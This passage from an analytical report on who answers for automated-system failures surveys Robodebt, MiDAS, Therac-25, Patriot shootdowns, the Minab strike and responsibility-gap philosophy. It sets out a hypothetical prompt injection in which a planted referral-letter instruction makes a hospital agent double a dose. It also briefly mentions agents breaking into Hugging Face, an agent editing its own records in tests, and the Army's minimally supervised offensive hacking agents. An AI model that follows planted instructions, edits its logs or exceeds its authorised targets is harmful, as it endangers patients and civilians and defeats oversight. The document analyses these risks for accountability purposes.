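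No public body counts security incidents involving AI across military, health and government systems. The federal inventory lists uses of AI but not failures. VA's safety reports had no category for AI, and CISA has not said how many attacks it responded to. The AI companies that disclosed incidents in 2026 each decided what to include. As a result, nobody can calculate even a rough rate of incidents per use, or say whether that rate is rising.

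VA's planned AI category could help military health care as well as VA's own hospitals, because VA shares its reporting system with the Defense Health Agency. A proposed repository of military AI incidents could cover other parts of the armed forces. Both would depend on staff recognising that AI had contributed to a problem. The head of AI at VA's patient-safety centre told the inspectors that this was "very tricky" and that the centre did not yet have the best answer.

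## Official inquiries into automated systems that failed

When an automated system does serious harm, a government can open an inquiry with powers that auditors and outside testers usually lack, such as compelling officials to testify. Completed investigations are therefore the best evidence of who is held responsible for such failures. Four well-documented cases involve US Patriot missile batteries, two systems that wrongly accused people of receiving too much in benefits, and a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25. All four systems followed rules written by programmers and were much simpler than today's AI agents, and none of the failures was caused by an attack. The cases are useful mainly because they show how institutions supervised the software and responded when it failed.

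### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

The software in a Patriot battery classifies each object its radar tracks, for example as an aircraft or an incoming missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to base when a battery in Kuwait classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Both crew members died. On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed its pilot, Nathan White.

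Soldiers nominally controlled each battery, but according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has no time to examine each track. But in 30 days of war the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

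Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005%, but two of the eleven engagements the board describes, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. If real targets are rare, software that rarely misclassifies an object can still be wrong in a large share of its actions. The same problem affects software that looks for fraud among mostly honest claimants.

Officials disagreed about the cause of the aircraft's loss. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, a device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and said the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. Britain's defence minister also pointed to the identification system, but added that inexperienced US troops had relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them, according to The Register (2004). Blaming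 the troops comes close to what scholars call a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a system's failure.

According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft because the Army had trained them for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles. The identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. The board also found that batteries received too little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone".

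The board recommended giving operators more control. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not name any individual at fault or mention compensation.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to work out whether people had been overpaid social security. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

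This method, called income averaging, could make an honest person appear to have hidden income. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and correctly reported no income. Averaging spread the earnings over the whole year at A$500 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have underreported their income by A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

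Formally, people had a chance to explain the difference before the government recorded a debt, but this shifted the work of checking from officials to claimants. The government recorded a debt against anyone who could not provide enough information, and collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), describes how officials disregarded repeated warnings. In late 2014, government lawyers raised concerns that income averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. According to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, its unfairness and probable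 illegality were apparent by early 2017. The government took nearly three more years to end it.

Over that time it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

Claimants began a class action in November 2019 and settled in 2021 for A$112 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The judge who approved the settlement was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He said one should usually choose the stuff-up when given a choice between a "stuff-up and a conspiracy", according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

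The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

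Two members of the class action used the new documents to try to overturn the first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which is in addition to the first and nearly five times as large. Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment that may give them more. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

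The second settlement was based partly on a claim that five senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. This remains an allegation because the government settled before trial. Justice Beach thought that the claim against the officials carried some risk, but that holding the government liable for their conduct would have been "smooth sailing".

In 2024 Australia's Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those still in government jobs received penalties such as fines and demotions. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

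### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The $52 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for discrepancies between people's claims and other records. It issued fraud rulings by itself from 1 October 2013 to 31 August 2015, the dates given in the State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023). The rulings automatically brought large fines, and the state seized money from people's wages and tax refunds.

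Claimants had a right to appeal, but the agency sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer checked. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. MiDAS was therefore the only one of the four systems to run without any human review.

The agency eventually reviewed about 40,000 fraud rulings that the software had made alone and found about 85% of them wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 fraud rulings in which staff had played a part, and about 44% of those were wrong. Staff involvement may have prevented many false accusations, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways.

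Claimants sued in 2015. On 29 January 2024, a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, calling it fair, reasonable and adequate, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That averages about $6,700 each before legal fees.

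The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected. Far fewer could claim, because a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling, which Legal News describes, excluded anyone from whom the state had first taken money before 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that the judge who approved the settlement congratulated the lawyers on winning "100 percent" or better for the people they could represent. Fewer than one in ten of the people affected were in that group. The state refunded money to others separately, but they received no share of the settlement, for which the legislature had set aside public money in 2022.

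### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. Software set the strength of the beam and checked that the right equipment was in place. If the strong beam fired without the target, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier models had separate hardware locks to prevent this, but AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software.

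No public commission investigated the accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The fullest account is a 1993 study by the software-safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who drew on regulators' files and court documents. They describe six overdoses in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987, at least three of them fatal, when only eleven of the machines were in use.

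An operator supervised each treatment from outside the room, using a screen, a camera and an intercom. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose. Investigators later estimated that he had received roughly 100 times the intended dose.

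AECL had told hospitals that such overdoses were impossible. After an earlier accident it blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Tyler hospital's physicist and the operator found out for themselves that the accidents there happened when the operator corrected the treatment settings so quickly that the software did not register part of the change. A different programming error caused a later overdose in Washington state. The machine skipped a safety check whenever a counter in the software returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass.

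Regulators in both countries had the machines taken out of routine use in February 1987, twenty months after the first overdose. Patients and families sued and reached private settlements. Leveson and Turner record no sanction against any individual. They also warn against blaming the accidents on particular programming errors, because fixing one error would have left the others in place, and a hardware lock could have stopped the beam in either case.

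### The school strike in Minab

In 2026, investigators began to examine a missile strike in which AI may have played a part. The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the AI-powered Maven Smart System helped planners identify priority targets in the campaign. This does not establish that Maven selected the school.

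A fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council made the main official finding released so far. On 17 September it reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound caused the damage. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports no finding about AI. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US State Department rejected it.

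The mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two strikes. Of those deaths, 22 were in another city, which leaves about 156 in Minab and matches the local prosecutor's final count. Iranian state media had earlier reported higher figures.

Claims about AI's role in the Minab school strike come from leaks and conflict. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary by an outlet hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who blamed people. Other reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, described a missed note that identified the site as a school.

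These accounts may be compatible, since staff could have made a human error by failing to update a database, and planners could then have relied too much on AI software that drew on it. Egypt Independent reported that the investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, and that an official told CNN the later delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. According to Crust News, in mid-October the Pentagon had not published the investigation and planned to hold it until after 3 November at the earliest. Because the findings are unpublished, the leaked claim of overreliance on AI remains an allegation.

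### Nominal supervision, old warnings and few sanctions

In three of the four older systems, someone could in theory have stopped the harm but lacked information they needed. The Patriot crews had little information beyond what their own battery showed them. Robodebt's claimants had to disprove a debt using records they might no longer have, and the operator in Texas could neither see nor hear the patient. Automation bias may have contributed, but even a sceptical supervisor would have struggled. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not have fixed any of these systems unless it also specified what that person must be able to see and do.

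The institutions received warnings before most of the harm occurred, but the people best placed to act on them often had a reason not to. Robodebt's sponsors expected their package of measures to save A$1.7 billion, and AECL was defending a product it had described as safe. Outsiders with less at stake, such as tribunal members and a hospital physicist, tended to be right earlier. Officials also receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong, so the correct ones were harder to recognize at the time than they seem in hindsight. But the tribunal had formally ruled on the method the government was using, and ignoring those rulings is much harder to excuse than ignoring an ordinary complaint.

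Institutions paid the known compensation in the two benefits cases with taxpayers' money. This helps victims, because no official could personally pay A$475 million. Some safety specialists also argue that punishing individuals discourages staff from reporting mistakes. That argument is much stronger for an operator who presses the wrong key than for a senior official who withholds legal advice from Cabinet. The Australian penalties came about five years after the scheme ended, and no comparable penalties are on record in the other three cases.

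These cases may also give too favourable a picture of accountability. Each failure killed or affected enough people to attract courts, journalists or regulators. A faulty system that harms a few hundred people may never be investigated.

### Telling an attack from an error

The causes of the four failures were hard to establish even though nobody had deliberately hidden them in the software. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine exactly why the Patriot incidents happened. After a suspected attack, investigators would first have to find out whether someone had deliberately caused the failure.

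Suppose a hospital's AI agent triples a patient's dose. The model may have misread a laboratory value, followed an instruction planted in a referral letter, or used a guideline that someone had altered. The log could be identical in all three cases. Investigators could tell them apart only if the hospital had kept the exact text the model read, including the guideline as it stood at the time. Without that record, an attacker could remove the best evidence of tampering by restoring the original guideline afterwards.

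Investigators of the older systems could also test their explanations by reproducing the failure. Anyone with a claimant's income records could recalculate a Robodebt by hand, and the physicist in Texas could make the Therac-25 fail by typing quickly. Reproducing a failure proves less with a language model, because its output varies between runs. If an agent triples the dose in two of 20 reruns, the mistake can happen without an attack, but an attack could still have caused the original error.

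Finding no trace of an intruder is reassuring only when the records are good. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 5% chance that an attack caused the overdose, and that errors never leave signs of intrusion. If 90% of attacks would leave a trace and they find none, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.5%:

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005

If poor logging means that only 30% of attacks would leave a trace, finding no trace lowers the chance that an attack occurred only to about 3.6%, so investigators have learned very little. The problem is worse if an agent can edit its own records, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

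The cause of a failure also affects who has to pay, so the parties may not be neutral. A hospital might prefer to blame a sophisticated attacker, while its supplier might prefer to blame the hospital's configuration. A military might keep evidence of an attack secret. The Robodebt claimants settled for A$112 million before they saw the documents that later helped them win far more. Victims of a failed AI agent could face the same disadvantage if the institution that harmed them holds the only copy of what the agent read.

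## Arguments about who is responsible

The victim of a failure may struggle to hold anyone responsible when a hospital, its supplier and an unknown attacker can each be made to look like the cause. Some philosophers go further and think that with certain machines no person deserves the blame, which they call a responsibility gap. They mean moral responsibility, which makes it fair to blame, praise or question a person for what happened. Courts apply different tests and sometimes make people who did nothing wrong pay.

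### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary products, which users can control because they learn from the maker's instructions what to expect. We blame the user who burns down a house with a normal candle, but we blame the maker if the candle explodes.

A machine that learns fits neither case. One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its programmers did the best they could and made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this means it will sometimes diagnose cancer in a healthy person. Clinics use the software because they have no expert, so nobody there can check the result.

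Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and considers in turn whether to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. Together, the two papers make this argument:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and could foresee it.
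2. For some actions of autonomous machines, the operator, the commander and the maker all lack that control or foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Matthias thinks society will not give up machines that learn, and wants morality and law to adapt to the gap in responsibility.

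### Testing the premises

The premise that responsibility requires control and foresight is convincing when an event was beyond anyone's influence, but less so when someone chose to give up control. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann describe a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure but drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the wheel during the seizure but is still responsible. Likewise, a commander can know that an autonomous weapon may kill civilians without being able to predict which ones.

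Matthias rejects the idea that knowing how often a machine fails can settle who is responsible for a particular failure. But we blame drunk drivers on much the same statistical basis, since nobody knows in advance which trip will end in a crash. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there could still be a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

Matthias's argument that makers lose control is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. Most current agents run on models whose weights do not change after release, so a developer can test the same model that a hospital will use. However, an agent's behaviour also depends on its memory and on what it reads. Programmers therefore still hand part of their control to the machine's surroundings, as Matthias observed, and in a prompt injection those surroundings include an attacker.

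Sparrow concedes that a commander who uses a merely unpredictable weapon remains responsible, just as one who fires long-range artillery that may miss does. His argument applies only to a machine that in some real sense chooses its own targets for its own reasons. A targeting tool that misreads a photograph does not do this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came closer, because they organised a plan that nobody had given them, but OpenAI had still chosen the task and loosened the safeguards.

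Both sides use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow argues that children make their own decisions in battle without being fully responsible for them, and that commanders do not control the children. Lauwaert and Oimann reply that most people would blame the officer who armed the child. Sparrow could answer that the officer is guilty of arming a child but not of the particular killing. The disagreement is then about whether someone who knowingly takes a risk is also responsible for the result. We usually think so, as with drunk drivers.

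The premise that machines cannot be held responsible is the least disputed. Sparrow argues that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and Lauwaert and Oimann agree that blame cannot affect current systems in the way responsibility requires.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

The epilepsy example suggests that deploying an unpredictable system can be blameworthy. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) take a related view in *The risks of autonomous machines*, arguing that there are no responsibility gaps because a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the question should be whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) propose replacing the idea of responsibility gaps with that of "control gaps", in which an agent has less control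 than morality requires.

This reply works well when an organisation ignored known risks, but less well when a system's risk was acceptable and it still harmed someone. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call that harm blameless, whereas Matthias and Sparrow would say that blame is called for but no one can fairly be blamed. The reply also leaves open who decides what risk is acceptable. In Utah, the state and a company decided, setting a target of 95% agreement with physicians before most patients had heard of the app.

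Lauwaert and Oimann also call the user the "most obvious culprit" when an autonomous car or weapon does harm. That is fair if the user chose the system freely, as the driver with epilepsy chose to drive, but a nurse whose employer installs an agent did not choose it.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every military action. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, which they call a "blank check".

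Sparrow mainly worried that it would be unfair to punish officers for acts they could not control. Punishment is less unfair if the officer agreed to take responsibility, and a general whose career depends on the outcome may insist on better testing. But an institution could also pick someone who needs the job and has no power to stop the system. The physician whose licence covers the Utah app's prescriptions is in a somewhat similar position, and the arrangement protects patients only if that physician can suspend the app. Accepting responsibility is therefore most useful when the person who accepts it also has authority over how the system is deployed.

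### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. The argument concerns answerability, the duty to explain one's conduct to those it harmed, which Kiener separates from blame. A lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck has done nothing wrong, but we would think the driver callous for shrugging and walking away. On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all meet that condition.

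This shows that blameless people can still owe victims something. It does not fully refute Matthias, because a family could receive six sincere explanations and still find that nobody deserves blame. Kiener also acknowledges that so much responsibility is hard to handle in practice.

Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when several people are responsible for a harm but it is hard in practice to establish how much each contributed. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody could be identified as responsible, even with perfect records. Most failures of AI agents are probably problems of many hands, and better logs and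 clearly assigned duties would help with those.

### Doubts that the gap matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. John Danaher accepts in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that they occur, but argues that we should sometimes welcome them because machines could relieve people of choices in which every option is terrible. One example might be deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Danaher's argument has little force where an institution adopts an agent to save money on work such as processing invoices, which doesn't involve such choices.

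Lauwaert and Oimann give another reason to tolerate a responsibility gap. Holding people responsible helps prevent further harm and affirms the victim's worth, but there are other ways to do both. An engineer can correct a faulty program without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour the dead.

But someone must want to correct the program. Robodebt's officials could have stopped using income averaging years earlier but lacked a strong enough reason to. Relatives also cannot learn from a funeral why a person died, and Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know.

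*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* criticises people who dismiss the problem, think it cannot be solved, or expect a single legal or technical fix. The paper distinguishes gaps in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and people's active sense of duty to prevent harm. An agency could close one gap and leave the others open, for example by paying compensation without explaining its decision.

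### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes blame falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, blaming the nearest person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

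American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. The autopilot had met its certification standard by handing over control as designed, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

The pilots made serious mistakes. Elish does not dispute this, but objects to blaming them for the whole accident when others had shaped what they could see and do. Elish chose a few well-known accidents, so the paper cannot show how often this happens. It includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, where the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the operators escaped blame partly because they could not have known about the malfunction, and partly because the accidents became public only after long inquiries. Operators may be most at risk of blame after a sudden, well-publicised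 accident in which they appeared to have a chance to intervene.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners say that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on what this means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They stress that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

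The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that if either were different, its behaviour would change accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A prescribing agent that got doses right only because most patients have healthy kidneys would fail in the same way.

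The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Two people who each understand only one of these things do not meet the condition. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this would leave a responsibility gap, which suggests that training could close some gaps.

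Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons are relevant to meaningful human control, and they accept that a system under such control can serve bad ends. This ambiguity matters for prompt injection because a hijacked agent responds very well to the attacker's reasons, and the attacker may understand both what the agent can do and that others would condemn the result. An institution therefore has to specify whose reasons count and prevent anyone else from steering the system. Information-flow control does part of this by blocking consequential actions based on untrusted text.

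### A planted instruction in a referral letter

Suppose a hospital's AI agent reads referral letters and updates drug orders. An attacker plants instructions in one letter, and the agent follows them and doubles a patient's dose of a blood thinner. A nurse sees the new order but not the letter or the old dose. Forty other requests are waiting, so the nurse approves it after eight seconds, and the patient suffers a serious bleed.

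The physician who wrote the original order had switched on automatic updates. The company that connected the model to the hospital's records had given the agent permission to change orders. The model's developer had published tests in which hidden instructions succeeded about 3% of the time.

An attacker whose deliberate act injures a patient is responsible for the injury, even if the attacker didn't know which patient would be hurt. If nobody identifies the attacker, the patient has no one to confront, but the attacker is still responsible.

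The nurse could have refused the order but had no way to tell that it was wrong. Blame would be fair if the screen had shown a clear warning, or if the nurse could easily have paused the queue to check a suspicious dose. Otherwise the nurse owes the patient at most an honest account of what happened. But the log shows the nurse's name beside the approval. The hospital can find that name in minutes, while it might take months to establish who gave the agent its permissions, so the nurse could easily become the moral crumple zone.

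The physician's responsibility depends on how free the choice was. A physician who turned on automatic updates to save time, knowing that the agent read outside letters, resembles the driver with epilepsy, but one who followed hospital policy without training on the risk does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users should check whether a system lets them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks possible.

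The hospital probably deserves the most blame after the attacker. Its managers chose to let the agent act on text written by outsiders, and they set a pace that made review nearly worthless. Official guidance had warned about prompt injection and excessive permissions. The hospital's best defence would be evidence that the agent prevented more dosing errors than it caused, but that would not explain why the nurse could not see the old dose. Many people made the hospital's decisions, and the manager who bought the agent may never have met the one who set the staffing levels.

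The integrator could have made the agent draft changes for a physician instead of entering them. The integrator might reply that it told the hospital about the risk, which would make the hospital responsible under Sparrow's argument about disclosed limitations. That is reasonable if the hospital could have chosen a safer setting and the warning was specific and not buried deep in a contract.

The developer had the least influence over what the agent could do in this hospital. It published its test results and could not have known about this letter. It would deserve much more blame if it had hidden the results or advertised the model as safe for unsupervised prescribing. On Kiener's account, the developer must still answer for its contribution, for example by helping investigators find out why the model followed the text.

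### The attacker's guilt and everyone else's

Kiener argues that a deliberate attack does not excuse other people or reduce their responsibility, quoting the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible, though neither is solely responsible.

The hospital case is different because neither the letter nor the agent's permissions would have caused the injury alone. Kiener calls this joint causation and thinks that degrees of responsibility may depend on one's theory of causation, but that everyone who contributed to the injury must still answer for it. Kiener's examples are assassins acting in parallel and blameless accidents, so they do not settle how to judge someone who carelessly gives a criminal an opportunity.

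Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a driver who may not be responsible for a crash because someone secretly tampered with the car's brakes. The driver is excused because they had no reason to suspect the tampering. A garage that left customers' cars unlocked after repeated warnings about sabotage could not use the same excuse. The nurse is like the driver, while the hospital and the integrator are more like the garage, because protecting patients from this known kind of attack was part of their job.

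The attacker's malice is a second, worse wrong, but it does not lessen the hospital's. If the referring clinic had typed the wrong dose by mistake and the agent had copied it into the order, the hospital would have been just as careless, because it would still have let an outside letter change a prescription with eight seconds of review.

The attack limits the hospital's guilt. Its managers exposed a patient to danger, which is less serious than trying to cause harm. They would deserve less blame, or none, if they had taken sensible precautions and a skilled attacker had found a method that nobody in their position could have anticipated. But they could have anticipated prompt injection through an ordinary letter, because David C had publicly warned about this kind of attack in 2025.

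## Who answers under present law and policy

If the patient injured by the planted referral letter sued, the court would decide who owed the patient a legal duty and whether the law allows a claim against them, rather than try to divide the blame fairly among everyone involved. A patient of a private hospital usually has several possible defendants, but a civilian hurt by a military system often has no one to sue, even when the mistake is obvious.

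### Human judgment over weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can supervise it and intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen.

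Designers of both kinds of weapon must ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The department has no formal definition of "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when to attack, then let the weapon find targets there. The standard therefore does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as if it did.

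Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the head of research joining the first and the head of acquisition the second. They check that the weapon will stay within the area and period its commander intended, that it will stop or ask for input if it cannot, and that it is protected against tampering. The directive lists enemy hacking, jamming and decoys among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for attacks as well as accidents.

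Some weapons do not go through this review. Supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles are exempt, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption, despite the shootdowns of 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about each waiver within 30 days, though soldiers may already have used the weapon by then. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

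DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the reviews, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that AI projects sometimes depart from the department's guidelines. The directive is an internal policy, so it gives an injured civilian no right to sue.

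### The Army's autonomous hacking agents

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". This exclusion covers ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme that is one of the least supervised systems the US military is known to be planning.

Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, described the programme from documents obtained by The Intercept. Its agents would move through an adversary's computer networks, find targets and "neutralize" them, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. A document for prospective contractors describes the programme as mainly offensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a public, official event page stating that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Companies submitted 65 proposals, and on 8 October 2026 the organisers picked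 one without naming the bidder. In its slides, the Army planned a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after work began. That date has probably slipped, because a contract was still to follow in October.

Because of the exclusion, software that wiped an enemy's servers would not need the approval of four senior officials, even though a drone that chose its own targets and destroyed the same servers normally would. Since the software needs no review, nobody has to issue a waiver, a step Congress would be told about.

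The law of war still covers cyberattacks in an armed conflict, and the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. Every quarter, it must also send them the results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons. There is a reasonable case for separate rules for cyber weapons, because software changes too often for officials to review every version as they would a new missile. But people have done most of the Army's hacking until now, so a commander who approved an operation could expect a soldier to notice if it was going wrong.

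Suppose an agent enters an enemy's military network, follows a shared supplier's connection into a civilian hospital and deletes patient records. The commander approved an operation against only the military network, and no operator saw the agent leave it. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that for now "humans are all responsible for risk". The official NOTUS quoted likewise placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. Neither statement makes clear whether the person who answers for the harm to the hospital would be the commander, the officer who set the agent's limits, or someone at the contractor who misjudged how it would behave.

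Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing inadvertent damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, said that giving autonomous AI agents a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the summer's incidents, in which agents attacked real companies during tests, are good evidence for the worry about unintended targets.

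Defensive agents may eventually raise the same problem. An Army adviser told a conference covered by DefenseScoop that a separate Army project is exploring agents that respond to intruders alongside an operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". The national cyber strategy of March 2026, quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, includes a promise to promote agents for network defence and "disruption". Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute say in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the governance needed to use such agents responsibly is underdeveloped.

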